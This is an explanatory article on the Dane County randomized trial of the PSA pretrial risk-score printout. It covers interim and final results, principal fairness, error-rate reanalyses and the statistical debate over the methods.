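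The printout could also affect defendants' conduct without changing bail. When the commissioner sent defendants to Pretrial Services, the county's supervision agency, he rarely specified how closely to supervise them. When he didn't, the agency followed the DMF in even-numbered cases and used its own judgment in odd-numbered ones. A difference in arrests between the groups could therefore come from supervision as well as bail.

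*Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) describes another problem, caused by repeat arrests. A person enters the trial a second time only if arrested again, and that may depend on the first bail decision and thus on the first printout, so the people who return may differ between the two groups. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only each person's first arrest in the trial, which leaves 1,891 cases from the first year.

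### The first year's data

Imai and colleagues used these cases to demonstrate a new statistical method and called the data preliminary. Greiner and colleagues estimated that their interim report, which covers all 2,262 hearings, contained about 20% of the information the trial would eventually provide. They wrote that it was "too early to draw conclusions" about whether the system was good, bad or neutral for the county. The interim data can suggest patterns to look for in the full data, but they do not support firm claims about the PSA.

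The table shows the average results for first arrests, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail over $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court (FTA) | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity (NCA) | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity (NVCA) | 5.2% | 6.3% |

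All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Imai and colleagues noticed a possible slight increase in new violent activity among women whose cases included the printout. The same difference was statistically significant in the larger set of hearings, but Greiner and colleagues did not trust the result because there were only 15 such cases among 478 women. If the printout made no difference, those 15 cases should divide about evenly between the groups. A split of 12 to 3 would pass the usual significance test, but 11 to 4 would not, so a single arrest could determine whether the result is significant.

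An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects in different groups. The same counts give these rates of signature bonds:

| | Without printout | With printout | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% | +5 points |
| Men | 74% | 72% | −2 points |
| Non-white defendants | 73% | 74% | +1 point |
| White defendants | 77% | 75% | −2 points |

The gap between women and men was 12 points with the printout and 5 without it, while the gap between white and non-white defendants was 1 point with it and 4 without. The margin of error is about 9 points on the change in the gender gap and 8 points on the change in the racial gap, so both changes could be due to chance. Imai and colleagues also found signs of a wider gender gap when they compared people who would behave alike under each bail decision.

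The clearest effects appear when the hearings are sorted by score. This table uses all 2,262 hearings.

| NCA score | Signature bond without printout | Signature bond with printout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 88.5% | +4.0 points |
| 2 | 86.2% | 92.0% | +5.8 points |
| 3 | 79.3% | 87.0% | +7.7 points |
| 4 | 71.9% | 64.7% | −7.2 points |
| 5 | 55.8% | 45.5% | −10.3 points |
| 6 | 41.3% | 25.0% | −16.3 points |

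With the printout, the commissioner was more lenient towards people with low scores and stricter towards people with high ones. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of signature bonds fell only from 71.1% to 68.9%. A group's mix of scores would therefore affect whether it gained or lost from the advice, as in the invented example of groups A and B.

The DMF may not have been the main influence. Signature bonds became less common at an NCA score of 4, even though that score did not by itself trigger a cash recommendation. This fits Hanson's statement that he relied more on the scores. Among people with the violence flag, which he said he largely ignored, the printout reduced signature bonds from 57% to 43%. Greiner and colleagues suggest that these people often had long criminal histories, which the printout set out more clearly than the prosecutor did.

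The interim report also describes a strong effect on the consistency of bail. The variance of bail amounts, a measure of their spread, was about half as large with the printout. But extreme values can dominate a variance, and most defendants had no cash bail while the highest amount was $1 million. Two extra million-dollar bails in the group without the printout would be enough to produce a difference this large. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary defendants were treated more consistently.

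### The final report

The researchers presented their full results to the county in January 2024. The public summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), confirms that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with an NCA score of 5, 45% received a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, at 30% with the printout and 19% without. Higher bail hardly differed, at 25% and 23%.

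These changes in decisions did not measurably change what happened afterwards. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% of cases without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. They concluded that the PSA had failed to bring the hoped-for improvements but had done no harm. When they asked Hanson about this possibility in 2019, he said he would be astonished if the printout had no effect on these outcomes.

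The data don't support the summary's claim that the system "simply had no effect". If hearings continued at the first year's pace, the whole trial covered about 5,600 of them, and the margin of error on the difference in new criminal activity would be a little over 2 percentage points. The printout could then have raised new criminal activity by as much as 3 points or lowered it by as much as 1. For women, who made up about a fifth of the first year's cases, the margin would be around 5 points, so an effect large enough to matter could easily go unnoticed.

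The summary does not name its measures of racial fairness or give any results by gender. In the interim report, the researchers used four measures, each calculated separately for Black and white defendants and for women and men, and planned to add others. Three of the four were the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the overall error rate. To calculate these, the researchers treated the PSA score as a prediction. For example, they might count an NCA score of 4 or more as a prediction that the defendant would be arrested again.

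We can learn little about the commissioner's decisions from these error rates. Court staff calculated the scores in both groups, so the printout could not change them. The rates could differ between the groups only by chance or if the printout changed who was later arrested. Suppose the commissioner had used the printout to jail more Black defendants who would never have committed a crime. They would have had the same scores and no new arrests whether they were jailed or released, so the false positive rate would have stayed the same. If the final report relied on similar measures, its finding on racial fairness offers limited reassurance.

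The remaining measure did include decisions, by comparing people with the same DMF recommendation. Among white defendants with the harshest recommendation, cash bail above $2,500, the printout reduced signature bonds from 55% to 34%. The researchers found no similar effect for Black defendants. The printout increased signature bonds by 9 percentage points among women with a signature bond recommendation and reduced them by 13 points among men with the harshest recommendation. But a significant effect in one group and none in another doesn't show that the effects differ. When Greiner and colleagues compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference. They also ran 84 tests for the overall error rate alone, and a few of so many tests will look significant by chance.

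### Weak predictions or weak bail?

Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses about why there was no effect on outcomes. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores.

That comparison probably understates how well the score worked. It counts someone who was free for a day the same as someone who was free for months, and people with high scores received cash bail more often. Suppose that 20% of people with low scores and 50% of people with high scores would miss court if they were free throughout. If half of the people with high scores are free for only a few days and miss nothing, the recorded rates will be 20% and 25%, and the score will look nearly useless even though it separated the groups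 well.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the PSA predicts only modestly well. DeMichele and colleagues (2020), in *Public safety assessment*, studied 164,597 Kentucky cases and found that its accuracy was about what the field generally accepts, which is not a demanding standard. In the three-county study described earlier, the new-crime score's AUC was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random scores. Weak prediction may therefore be part of the answer in Dane County, but the data in the summary don't establish it.

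The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect on people's behavior. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of people would miss court or be arrested again with a signature bond but not with, for example, low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way under either decision. The 5% should include people who avoid both outcomes only because they can't pay bail and stay in jail, so the share deterred by the threat of losing money may be even smaller.

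The first-year counts are consistent with this estimate. New criminal activity occurred in 29% of cases with a signature bond and 30% of cases with cash bail up to $1,000. With higher bail the rate was 14%, perhaps because more of these people stayed in jail. But the trial randomized the printout, not the bail, and the commissioner presumably set cash bail for people who seemed riskier. Without cash bail, they might have been arrested more often than the people with signature bonds. If so, the similar rates would mean that cash bail had reduced arrests. Statistical adjustment can account for recorded differences, such as scores and charges, but not for everything the commissioner heard. Imai and colleagues include a check on how much unrecorded differences could change their results. If the commissioner set cash bail because of unrecorded risks, the true share of people who respond to it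 could be higher than 5%.

An effect on crime would have been hard to detect even if a much higher share of people responded to bail. At an NCA score of 5, the printout moved 13 of every 100 people from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5% of those people respond to bail, the printout changed the conduct of fewer than one person in 100, and if 25% respond, about three. The effect across the whole trial would have been smaller, because the printout led to milder bail for people with low scores. The lack of a measurable effect on crime is therefore weak evidence against the PSA's predictions, since a more accurate score that changed as few decisions would also have had little effect.

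Neither explanation accounts for the unchanged time in jail. Someone who receives a signature bond instead of cash bail should usually get out sooner, however they behave afterwards. One likely reason is that the milder and stricter decisions offset each other, and another is that many people may have been able to pay bail of $500 or less. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also notes that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail does not alone determine whether someone goes home. A person with a signature bond may remain in jail for a probation violation or another case. In the first year, defendants averaged 52.0 days in jail with the printout and 55.7 days without it, but the true effect could plausibly range from 10.5 fewer days to 2.9 more.

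### Other trial sites and the PSA in Dane County today

Trials in other places could show whether the Dane County results are typical. A document published by Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa news site, describes a trial planned for Polk and Linn Counties, which began using the PSA in 2018. The plan was to randomize cases for two years and follow them for another two. In January 2024, Danser and colleagues were still investigating whether their two explanations held at other trial sites, and promised to report the combined results later.

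Unlike the Dane County trial, a trial in four Utah counties described in *Triage Score* (2026) randomized people rather than cases, so a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group. This prevents a judge from seeing someone's printout in one case and then deciding another of that person's cases without it. Utah judges also made the first release decision from paper files, without a hearing. They had the charges, the police affidavit and any criminal history they looked up themselves. With no lawyers to argue about the defendant's record or circumstances, a printed score might have more influence than in Dane County.

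Timing can also limit the effect of advice. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, MDRC's *Pretrial Justice Reform Study* found that most changes in release conditions came before staff had completed the PSA report, so the PSA could have had only a small effect on how judges set those conditions. Black defendants were more likely than others to be rated high-risk, but MDRC found no effect of the PSA on racial disparities.

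Dane County kept the PSA after the trial. According to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (Dane County Criminal Justice Council, 2019), the printout became available for all defendants in custody, regardless of case number, from January 3, 2020. After the disappointing final report, the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still described the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use. The county has since begun a wider review of its pretrial system, covering decisions from the first contact with police to the end of a case (WisPolitics, *Dane County selected for strategic pretrial planning project*).

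## Comparing defendants who would behave alike: principal fairness in Dane County

In Dane County, the printout led the commissioner to set cash bail less often for people with low scores and more often for people with high scores. Whether these changes were improvements depends on what the people affected would have done without cash bail. Cash bail helps if it stops a person from committing a crime, but it is only a burden on someone who would not have committed one anyway. Imai and colleagues developed a method to estimate how the printout changed decisions for each kind of person. They also used it to compare women with men, and white men with non-white men, among people who would behave alike. Their results suggest that the printout widened the gap in bail decisions between women and men but left the racial gap among men unchanged. Both findings rest on assumptions that several statisticians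 disputed when the Royal Statistical Society discussed the paper.

### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

In the simplest version of the method, a judge either jails or releases each person, and the outcome is whether the person commits a new crime before the case ends. Y(0) is the person's outcome if released and Y(1) is their outcome if jailed, with 1 for a new crime and 0 for none. Each person belongs to one of four principal strata, one for each combination of the two values.

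| Stratum | If released, Y(0) | If jailed, Y(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No crime | No crime |
| Preventable | Crime | No crime |
| Risky | Crime | Crime |
| Backlash | No crime | Crime |

Defendants can belong to the risky stratum because jail does not prevent every crime, and Imai and colleagues found some new crimes among jailed defendants in their data. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) gives the name "backlash" to people who would commit a crime only if the judge jailed them.

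A person's stratum depends on the outcome in question. Someone can be safe with respect to violent crime and preventable with respect to missed court dates. For a given outcome, the person stays in the same stratum whatever the judge decides and whether or not the judge sees a risk score.

The effect of advice within a stratum is the share of its members the judge jails with advice minus the share jailed without it. Advice that works as intended would raise the jailing rate among preventable people and lower it among safe people. For risky people, whether a higher or lower rate is better depends on what jailing them costs society.

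### Four assumptions

Nobody can observe a person's stratum, because the record contains only one of the two outcomes. Imai and colleagues rely on four assumptions instead:

- Randomization: whether a case gets the printout has nothing to do with the defendant. Apart from chance, each stratum therefore makes up the same share of cases with and without it.
- No direct effect: the printout influences conduct only through the bail decision, so a defendant who gets a signature bond behaves the same way whether or not the commissioner saw a score.
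- Monotonicity: a stricter decision never causes a crime or a missed court date. This rules out the backlash stratum.
- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same recorded traits, the decision is unrelated to how they would behave. This holds if the data include everything the commissioner took into account.

Randomization, no direct effect and monotonicity are enough to find the direction of the effect in each stratum. The first-year counts for new criminal activity illustrate this, with the choice being between a signature bond and cash bail instead of release and jail.

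| | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Cash bail, no new crime | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| Cash bail, new crime | 5.6% | 6.0% |

Under monotonicity, a person who commits no crime on a signature bond would not have committed one under cash bail either, so everyone in the top row is safe. The share of safe people is the same with and without the printout, so the rise from 52.4% to 53.1% means the commissioner gave safe people signature bonds slightly more often. Everyone in the bottom row is risky, and the rise there means risky people received cash bail slightly more often. The share of cases with a crime fell from 28.0% to 27.3%. Risky people offend under either decision, so the fall must be due to preventable people receiving cash bail more often.

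Supporters of the PSA would welcome the direction of all three changes, except perhaps the one for risky people, but each change is far smaller than its margin of error. The same calculation for violent crime gives less welcome results, because the commissioner appears slightly more lenient towards preventable people and slightly stricter towards safe people, though chance could again explain both.

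The size of an effect is harder to determine because it depends on how many people are in the stratum. At least 53% of defendants were safe, because that many had a signature bond and committed no crime, and at most 72% were safe, because 28% committed a crime. Dividing the change of 0.7 percentage points by either share gives an effect on safe people of about 1 point. Preventable people could make up between 1% and 41% of defendants, so the effect on them could be anywhere from 2 to 100 points.

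Unconfoundedness narrows this range to a single estimate. Suppose that among people with the same gender, age, race, charges and criminal history, 30% of those with signature bonds and 20% of those with cash bail commit a new crime. If the commissioner's choice had nothing to do with how they would behave, then 20% of these people are risky, 10% are preventable and 70% are safe. The researchers use a statistical model to estimate these probabilities for each defendant. They then estimate the effect among safe people by averaging over all cases, weighting each by the defendant's estimated probability of being safe.

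Suppose half of all defendants have short records and half have long ones. Among those with short records, 80% are safe and 10% are preventable. Among those with long records, 40% are safe and 30% are preventable. The printout lowers the rate of cash bail by 6 percentage points for short records and raises it by 6 points for long ones. The effect among safe people is then (0.8 × −6 + 0.4 × 6) / (0.8 + 0.4) = −2 points, and the effect among preventable people is (0.1 × −6 + 0.3 × 6) / (0.1 + 0.3) = +3 points. The calculation assigns the same effect to safe and preventable people with the same record because, under unconfoundedness, the commissioner can't distinguish between them. Any estimated difference between strata must therefore come from differences in recorded traits.

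Two of the other assumptions are also open to doubt. Monotonicity fails if people commit crimes because they struggle to raise bail money, a possibility Imai and colleagues acknowledge. The printout may have affected defendants' conduct directly, because it influenced how closely the county supervised some of them.

### Principal fairness and the gap between groups

A judge satisfies principal fairness if people in the same stratum are equally likely to get each decision, whatever their race or gender. Imai and Jiang write this as Pr(D | R, A) = Pr(D | R), where D is the decision, R is the stratum and A is the protected trait. The criterion allows a judge to jail men more often than women if more of the men are risky, but not to jail safe men more often than safe women.

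The Dane County analysis uses three levels of decision: a signature bond (0), cash bail up to $1,000 (1) and cash bail over $1,000 (2). This splits the preventable stratum in two. Any cash bail would prevent the outcome for "easily preventable" people, while only the higher amount would do so for those whom the paper calls "preventable". Within stratum r, the measure of unfairness is

Δ_r(z) = max |Pr(D(z) ≥ d | A = a, R = r) − Pr(D(z) ≥ d | A = a′, R = r)|,

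where z is 1 with the printout and 0 without it. The maximum is taken over the groups a and a′ and the levels d. Suppose that without advice, 25% of safe men and 20% of safe women get cash bail, and that 10% of safe men and 7% of safe women get cash bail over $1,000. The differences are 5 points and 3 points, so Δ is 5 points. In the Dane County data, the largest difference was always the one for any cash bail. Advice makes decisions fairer in a stratum if Δ_r(1) is smaller than Δ_r(0).

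The next table continues the example with three invented courts. In each one, advice increases Δ from 5 to 11 points.

| Cash bail among safe people | Women | Men | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three courts without advice | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Court 1 with advice | 14% | 25% | 11 points |
| Court 2 with advice | 20% | 31% | 11 points |
| Court 3 with advice | 9% | 20% | 11 points |

In Court 1, the gap widens only because the judge treats women more leniently. Six of every 100 safe women no longer face unnecessary cash bail, and nothing changes for men. By this measure the decisions became less fair, yet no defendant is worse off. In Court 2, six of every 100 safe men now face unnecessary bail. In Court 3, both women and men benefit. Δ alone can't distinguish these courts, so we also need to look at the effect in each group. Δ also doesn't show which group the gap disadvantages, so it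 would not change if a 5-point gap against men became a 5-point gap against women.

Leniency also causes harm when the people who benefit are preventable rather than safe. A preventable woman benefits from getting a signature bond instead of cash bail, but the crime she then commits harms its victim.

### Comparison with error-rate balance

Principal fairness resembles error-rate balance, one of the criteria in the COMPAS dispute, but a judge's decisions can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Imai and Jiang show this with two invented groups of 500 people each.

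| Jailed by the judge | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Preventable people | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Risky people | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Backlash people | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Everyone who committed a new crime | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Everyone who did not | 100 of 250 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

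The judge jails the same share of both groups in every stratum, so the decisions satisfy principal fairness. But they fail error-rate balance, because among people who committed a new crime, the judge had jailed 60% of group A and 50% of group B. This happens because group A contains more risky people, whom the judge jails most often.

The example also shows why observed conduct is a poor basis for counting a judge's mistakes. In group A, the judge jailed 100 people who committed no new crime. Someone counting errors by conduct would class all 100 as wrongly jailed, but 70 of them were preventable cases, people who committed no new crime only because they were in jail.

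Imai and Jiang also discuss a criterion from Coston and colleagues that avoids this problem by sorting people according to what they would do if released. The judge in the example narrowly fails this criterion too, jailing 66% of the people in group A who would commit a crime if released and 62% of those in group B.

If both groups have the same mix of strata, these conflicts disappear, and a judge who satisfies principal fairness also satisfies the other criteria. Imai and Jiang expect the mix to differ in many real applications because discrimination affects people's circumstances, which affect how they behave. They do not think that race makes anyone inherently more dangerous.

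Principal fairness also differs from a rule against considering race or gender. In another of Imai and Jiang's examples, one group tends to score higher on a trait that has nothing to do with crime. A judge who jails everyone above a single cutoff, without looking at group membership, jails 84% of that group and 36% of the other in every stratum. Separate cutoffs for the two groups would bring both rates to 36% and satisfy principal fairness. The presence or absence of a gap within a stratum therefore does not prove whether the judge considered race or gender.

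### The estimates by gender and race

Imai and colleagues estimated that about 68% of the Dane County defendants were safe, 5% were easily preventable and 8% were preventable. The pattern was similar for missed court dates and new crime. This leaves 19% who were risky, although the researchers describe that group as very small in a note. For violent crime, more than 93% were safe.

The 5% may partly result from the model's assumption that higher bail never increases crime. In the raw counts, new crime was about as common with cash bail up to $1,000 as with a signature bond.

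On these estimates, setting cash bail over $1,000 for everyone would prevent a crime for 13 of every 100 people and would be unnecessary for 68. That would make sense only if preventing a crime mattered at least about five times as much as avoiding an unnecessary cash bail. Imai and colleagues did a more detailed calculation using each defendant's traits and found that a signature bond was the best decision for the vast majority of defendants, unless a crime or missed court date was considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. This was true even of most people for whom the DMF recommended cash bail.

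For women, the estimates suggest that the printout led to more signature bonds in all three strata shown, whichever outcome the researchers used. It therefore does not seem to have helped the commissioner distinguish safe women from preventable ones. For men, the pattern was clearest for violent crime. The printout seemed to make decisions stricter for easily preventable and preventable men but had little effect on safe men, as useful advice should. Imai and colleagues describe this evidence as only suggestive.

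Without the printout, the commissioner already set cash bail more often for men than for women in the same stratum, and more often for non-white men than for white men. These gaps were relatively small but statistically significant. With the printout, the gap between women and men was wider on average. The increase was largest, and statistically significant, among preventable and easily preventable people in the analysis of violent crime. The racial comparison covers only men, because there were too few women. The printout did not detectably change the gap between non-white and white men, and among safe men the gap was essentially the same with and without it.

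In the raw counts, the gap widened by nearly 7 points, and milder decisions for women account for about 5 of them. The result looks more like Court 1 than Court 2, although neither group's change is large enough to rule out chance.

The significant result for violent crime is based on very little data. Only 109 of the 1,891 cases involved new violent criminal activity. If 93% of the 400 women were safe, only about 28 belonged to any other stratum, and they can't be identified individually. The estimates for them come from the commissioner's decisions about all the women, with more weight on those whose records were associated with violence in the model. Imai and colleagues also used a second method with weaker assumptions, which gave similar but less certain results for missed court dates and new crime. They did not report its results for violent crime because there were too few cases.

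Across all defendants, the model's estimates tentatively suggest that the printout made decisions stricter for people whose violence bail could prevent. If so, violent crime should have fallen, but the raw counts were slightly higher with the printout. The rise may be due to chance, so it doesn't contradict the model, but it is a reason to doubt even the direction of the effect.

The researchers' software guide on R-universe, *Replication Codes for Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, says of the interim data, "We use them only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions."

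### The claim that the tool "exhibits gender bias"

Press coverage was less cautious. VentureBeat's *Study finds crime-predicting judicial tool exhibits gender bias* reported evidence that "the algorithm encourages prejudice against men", citing the judge's greater likelihood of setting cash bail for men than for women in the same risk category. But the judge did this without the PSA too, so only the widening of the gap could be attributed to the PSA. VentureBeat interpreted the racial gap in the opposite way, taking its existence without the PSA as a sign that the judge was biased.

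The headline also confuses the score with a judge's response to it. The PSA does not use gender, and *Where's the bias* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of bias by sex in the score itself in Kentucky. The three-county test described earlier found some signs of bias, but against women, whose risk the score sometimes overstated. The Dane County data suggest that one commissioner may have treated women and men more differently when he had the printout, mostly because he was more lenient towards women.

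### Objections at the Royal Statistical Society

The Royal Statistical Society's *DeMO* (2022) advertised an online discussion of the paper for February 8, 2022. The Society's journal published the paper in 2023 with comments from other researchers. Some accepted the method but questioned its use. Kumar (2023), in *Kuldeep Kumar's contribution to the Discussion*, thought the method looked sound but was unsure about its practical applications in criminal justice. Others raised more basic objections, which the research team behind the paper answered in a published reply.

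One objection was that judges know things that are missing from the data, and the paper itself mentions the defendant's job, family and length of time in the community. A person with a steady job may be more likely both to get a signature bond and to come to court. If so, defendants given signature bonds differ from those given cash bail in more than their bail, and unconfoundedness fails. *Reply to the discussants of "Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making"* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) answers that the researchers were collecting transcripts of the hearings to fill this gap. It also cites their sensitivity analysis, which estimates how the results would change if the assumption were wrong.

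The analysis uses one equation for the strictness of the decision and another for the defendant's risk. Recorded traits leave part of each unexplained, and ρ is the correlation between the two unexplained parts. Unconfoundedness means that ρ is zero. If ρ is positive, the commissioner was stricter with people who were riskier than their records suggested, perhaps because of something he heard in court. Imai and colleagues repeated their estimates with ρ set to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The overall pattern stayed much the same, but the estimates for women became very uncertain at higher values, especially for violent crime. Even 0.3 is not an extreme value, since it means that the unrecorded influences on the decision account for only 9% of the unexplained variation in risk.

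Another problem is that other traits correlate with gender. Suppose that a judge sets cash bail for 10% of people with short records and 40% of people with long ones, and never considers gender. If 80% of safe women and 60% of safe men have short records, the judge will set cash bail for 16% of safe women and 22% of safe men. This 6-point gap violates principal fairness, although the judge treats women and men with the same record alike. If advice changes the two rates to 5% and 50%, the gap grows to 9 points, even though the judge still ignores gender.

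Imai and colleagues warn that factors correlated with gender and race could explain their findings. One solution would be to compare women and men in the same stratum who also have similar records. Mats Stensrud, Vanessa Didelez and Aaron Sarvet pointed out that an earlier version of Imai and Jiang's work had considered such conditional comparisons, but the Dane County analysis did not use them. Imai and colleagues replied that policymakers and society, not statisticians, should decide which traits to hold constant. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, comparing people with equal records would hide part of the unfairness. But without any conditional comparison, the Dane County estimates can't show whether the commissioner responded to gender or to something associated with it.

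Some discussants questioned the trial rather than the analysis. King argued that jail was too serious for randomization and pointed out that defendants had not consented. The researchers answered that nobody knew whether the PSA would help, so they were not knowingly harming anyone by providing or withholding it. They compared the trial to tests of cancer drugs, which randomize treatment even though patients may die. They also said that a three-minute hearing left no time for informed consent, and that the intervention was on the judge rather than the defendant. Conti and Cuellar asked how far results from one county would apply elsewhere, and the researchers said they were running trials in other places.

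The deepest disagreement was about the strata. Stensrud, Didelez and Sarvet (*Discussion of ‘Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making’*, 2023) objected that the effects within strata rely on ideas "for which we cannot ever obtain empirical evidence". No trial can both jail and release the same person, so nobody can check whether a particular defendant was safe or preventable. Sarvet and Stensrud (*Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud's contribution to the Discussion*, 2023) recalled an old comparison of such quantities to a "magic can opener", from a joke about economists who solve practical problems by assuming they already have the solution. The statistician Philip Dawid argued that it was enough to compare decisions and outcomes with and without the printout.

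Imai and colleagues reply that this comparison does not show whether the printout helps judges do their job, which is to prevent crime without being unnecessarily harsh. Even if the printout led to stricter decisions and less crime, many of the stricter decisions might still have fallen on people who would never have offended. They make a similar argument against one of Stensrud and colleagues' alternatives, counting "failed detentions", cases where a jailed person commits a crime anyway. If the person would have committed a crime under any decision, it is not clear that jailing them was a failure.

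As the critics say, nobody can verify an individual's stratum, but this matters less for some results than for others. Given randomization, no direct effect and monotonicity, anyone can work out the direction of the printout's effect in each stratum from counts that can be checked. Estimating the sizes of the effects and the gaps between groups also requires knowing the share of people in each stratum. A trial that randomized bail itself could estimate those shares without assuming unconfoundedness, but a court would be unlikely to allow it. An evaluator could also avoid the strata by counting the judge's errors in each group based only on what each person would do if released, regardless of how they would have behaved in jail.

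## Counting the judge's errors by group: the 2025 and 2026 reanalyses

A judge's errors can be defined by whether each defendant would have committed a new crime on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which members of the Dane County research team published in final form in September 2025, uses this definition to compare the commissioner's errors with and without the printout. The printout made no significant difference to his errors for women, men, white or non-white defendants. If the recommendation had decided every case, more people would have received unnecessary cash bail, and the evidence for this was clearest among non-white and male defendants. A 2026 paper from the same team also considers how people behave after a judge sets cash bail, using a second trial in Utah.

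### Why the change is known when the errors are not

In this framework, a judge makes a false positive error by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended on a signature bond, and a false negative error by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends. In the COMPAS dispute, the same terms described the score's errors.

Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because once a judge sets cash bail, nobody sees what the person would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). The total number of errors is therefore unknown, but a randomized trial can still show how much the printout changed that number. The table shows an invented trial with 100 people in each half.

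| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negatives) | 20 | 19 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 55 | 58 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 23 |

False negatives fell by one and false positives by three, so total errors fell by four. Let H be the number of people in each half who would not offend on a signature bond. Random assignment makes H the same in both halves, apart from chance. Without the printout, 55 of these people got a signature bond, and the other H − 55 got cash bail and were false positives. With the printout, 58 got a signature bond, leaving H − 58 false positives, which is three fewer whatever H is.

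This calculation needs fewer assumptions than the estimates of principal fairness. It works even if the commissioner heard things in court that aren't in the data, and even if cash bail sometimes causes crime. It requires the printout to be randomly assigned and to affect conduct only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail.

According to the paper, the trial's design guarantees both. The second is doubtful, because the printout could also affect how closely the county supervised people. If closer supervision in the printout half of the invented trial stopped two of the 20 offenders, the calculation would show two fewer false negatives and two fewer false positives, even if the judge made identical decisions in both halves.

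Applied to the first-year counts of new crime in Dane County, the calculation shows that false negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points and false positives by 0.7. The total error rate fell by 1.8 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

### No significant change in any group

The published analysis uses a slightly updated version of the same 1,891 first arrests and adjusts for recorded traits such as age, charges and criminal history. For new crime, the researchers found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors, either overall or for women, men, white or non-white defendants. The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports the same for missed court dates and violent crime. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report to the county did not include this analysis.

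The researchers describe their estimates as relatively precise, but this is hard to accept for the estimates about women, because only about 200 women were in the group with the printout and 200 in the group without. Before any statistical adjustment, the margin of error on the change in the judge's total error rate for women is about 15 percentage points, so the printout could have added or removed an error for one woman in ten without the trial detecting it.

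Four separate null results also don't establish that the gaps between groups stayed the same. If errors fell by 4 points for women and rose by 4 points for men, neither change would be statistically significant in a trial of this size, but the gap would have changed by 8 points. The method could estimate this change by subtracting one group's change from the other's, but the paper does not report that comparison.

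The researchers also measure errors as a share of all defendants rather than of harmless defendants, which affects comparisons between groups with different shares of harmless people. Suppose the printout spares 3 of every 100 people in each of two groups from unnecessary cash bail. If 60 of every 100 people are harmless in one group and 75 in the other, a harmless person's chance of facing cash bail falls by 5 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second. In Dane County, the overall share of harmless people could be between 53% and 78%.

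The printout raised the commissioner's rate of agreement with the DMF recommendation from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%. In the preprint, the researchers found this increase especially among white and male defendants. But agreement improves decisions only if the recommendation is better than the judge's own choice, or if the judge learns when to reject it. To test whether he had learned this, the researchers looked separately at people with a cash bail recommendation. If the commissioner had become better at rejecting such recommendations, he would have given signature bonds to more of the harmless people without also giving them to more of those who went on to offend. The researchers found no significant evidence of this.

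They also searched for a rule for when to show the printout. For new crime, their preferred rule shows it only for people who have the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. Compared with never showing the printout, this rule would prevent about one error per 100 cases. The researchers conclude that judges should see the PSA only in extreme cases.

The preprint's results for the other outcomes don't fit that conclusion. For missed court dates and violent crime, a rule that favors people with high scores would prevent almost no errors. A rule that favors people with low scores would prevent about three errors per 100 cases for missed court dates and two for violent crime. All of these estimates are probably too high, because the researchers used the same data to choose the rules and to estimate their benefits.

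### If the recommendation decided every case

The trial had no group in which the recommendation replaced the judge, but the researchers know what was recommended in every case and can ask what would have happened if the county had always followed the recommendation. When the judge and the recommendation agree, their errors are the same, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison.

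In a hypothetical group of 100 people, the judge has no printout. For 20 of them, the recommendation is cash bail but the judge gives a signature bond, and 5 of the 20 offend. Following the recommendation would remove those 5 false negatives but turn the other 15 people into false positives. For another 10 people, the recommendation is a signature bond but the judge sets cash bail. An unknown number, k, of these 10 would have offended on a signature bond, so following the recommendation would remove 10 − k false positives and add k false negatives.

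Following the recommendation would add 5 + k false positives and k − 5 false negatives, for a total of 2k more errors. The data only narrow k to between 0 and 10, so the increase could be anywhere from 0 to 20 errors.

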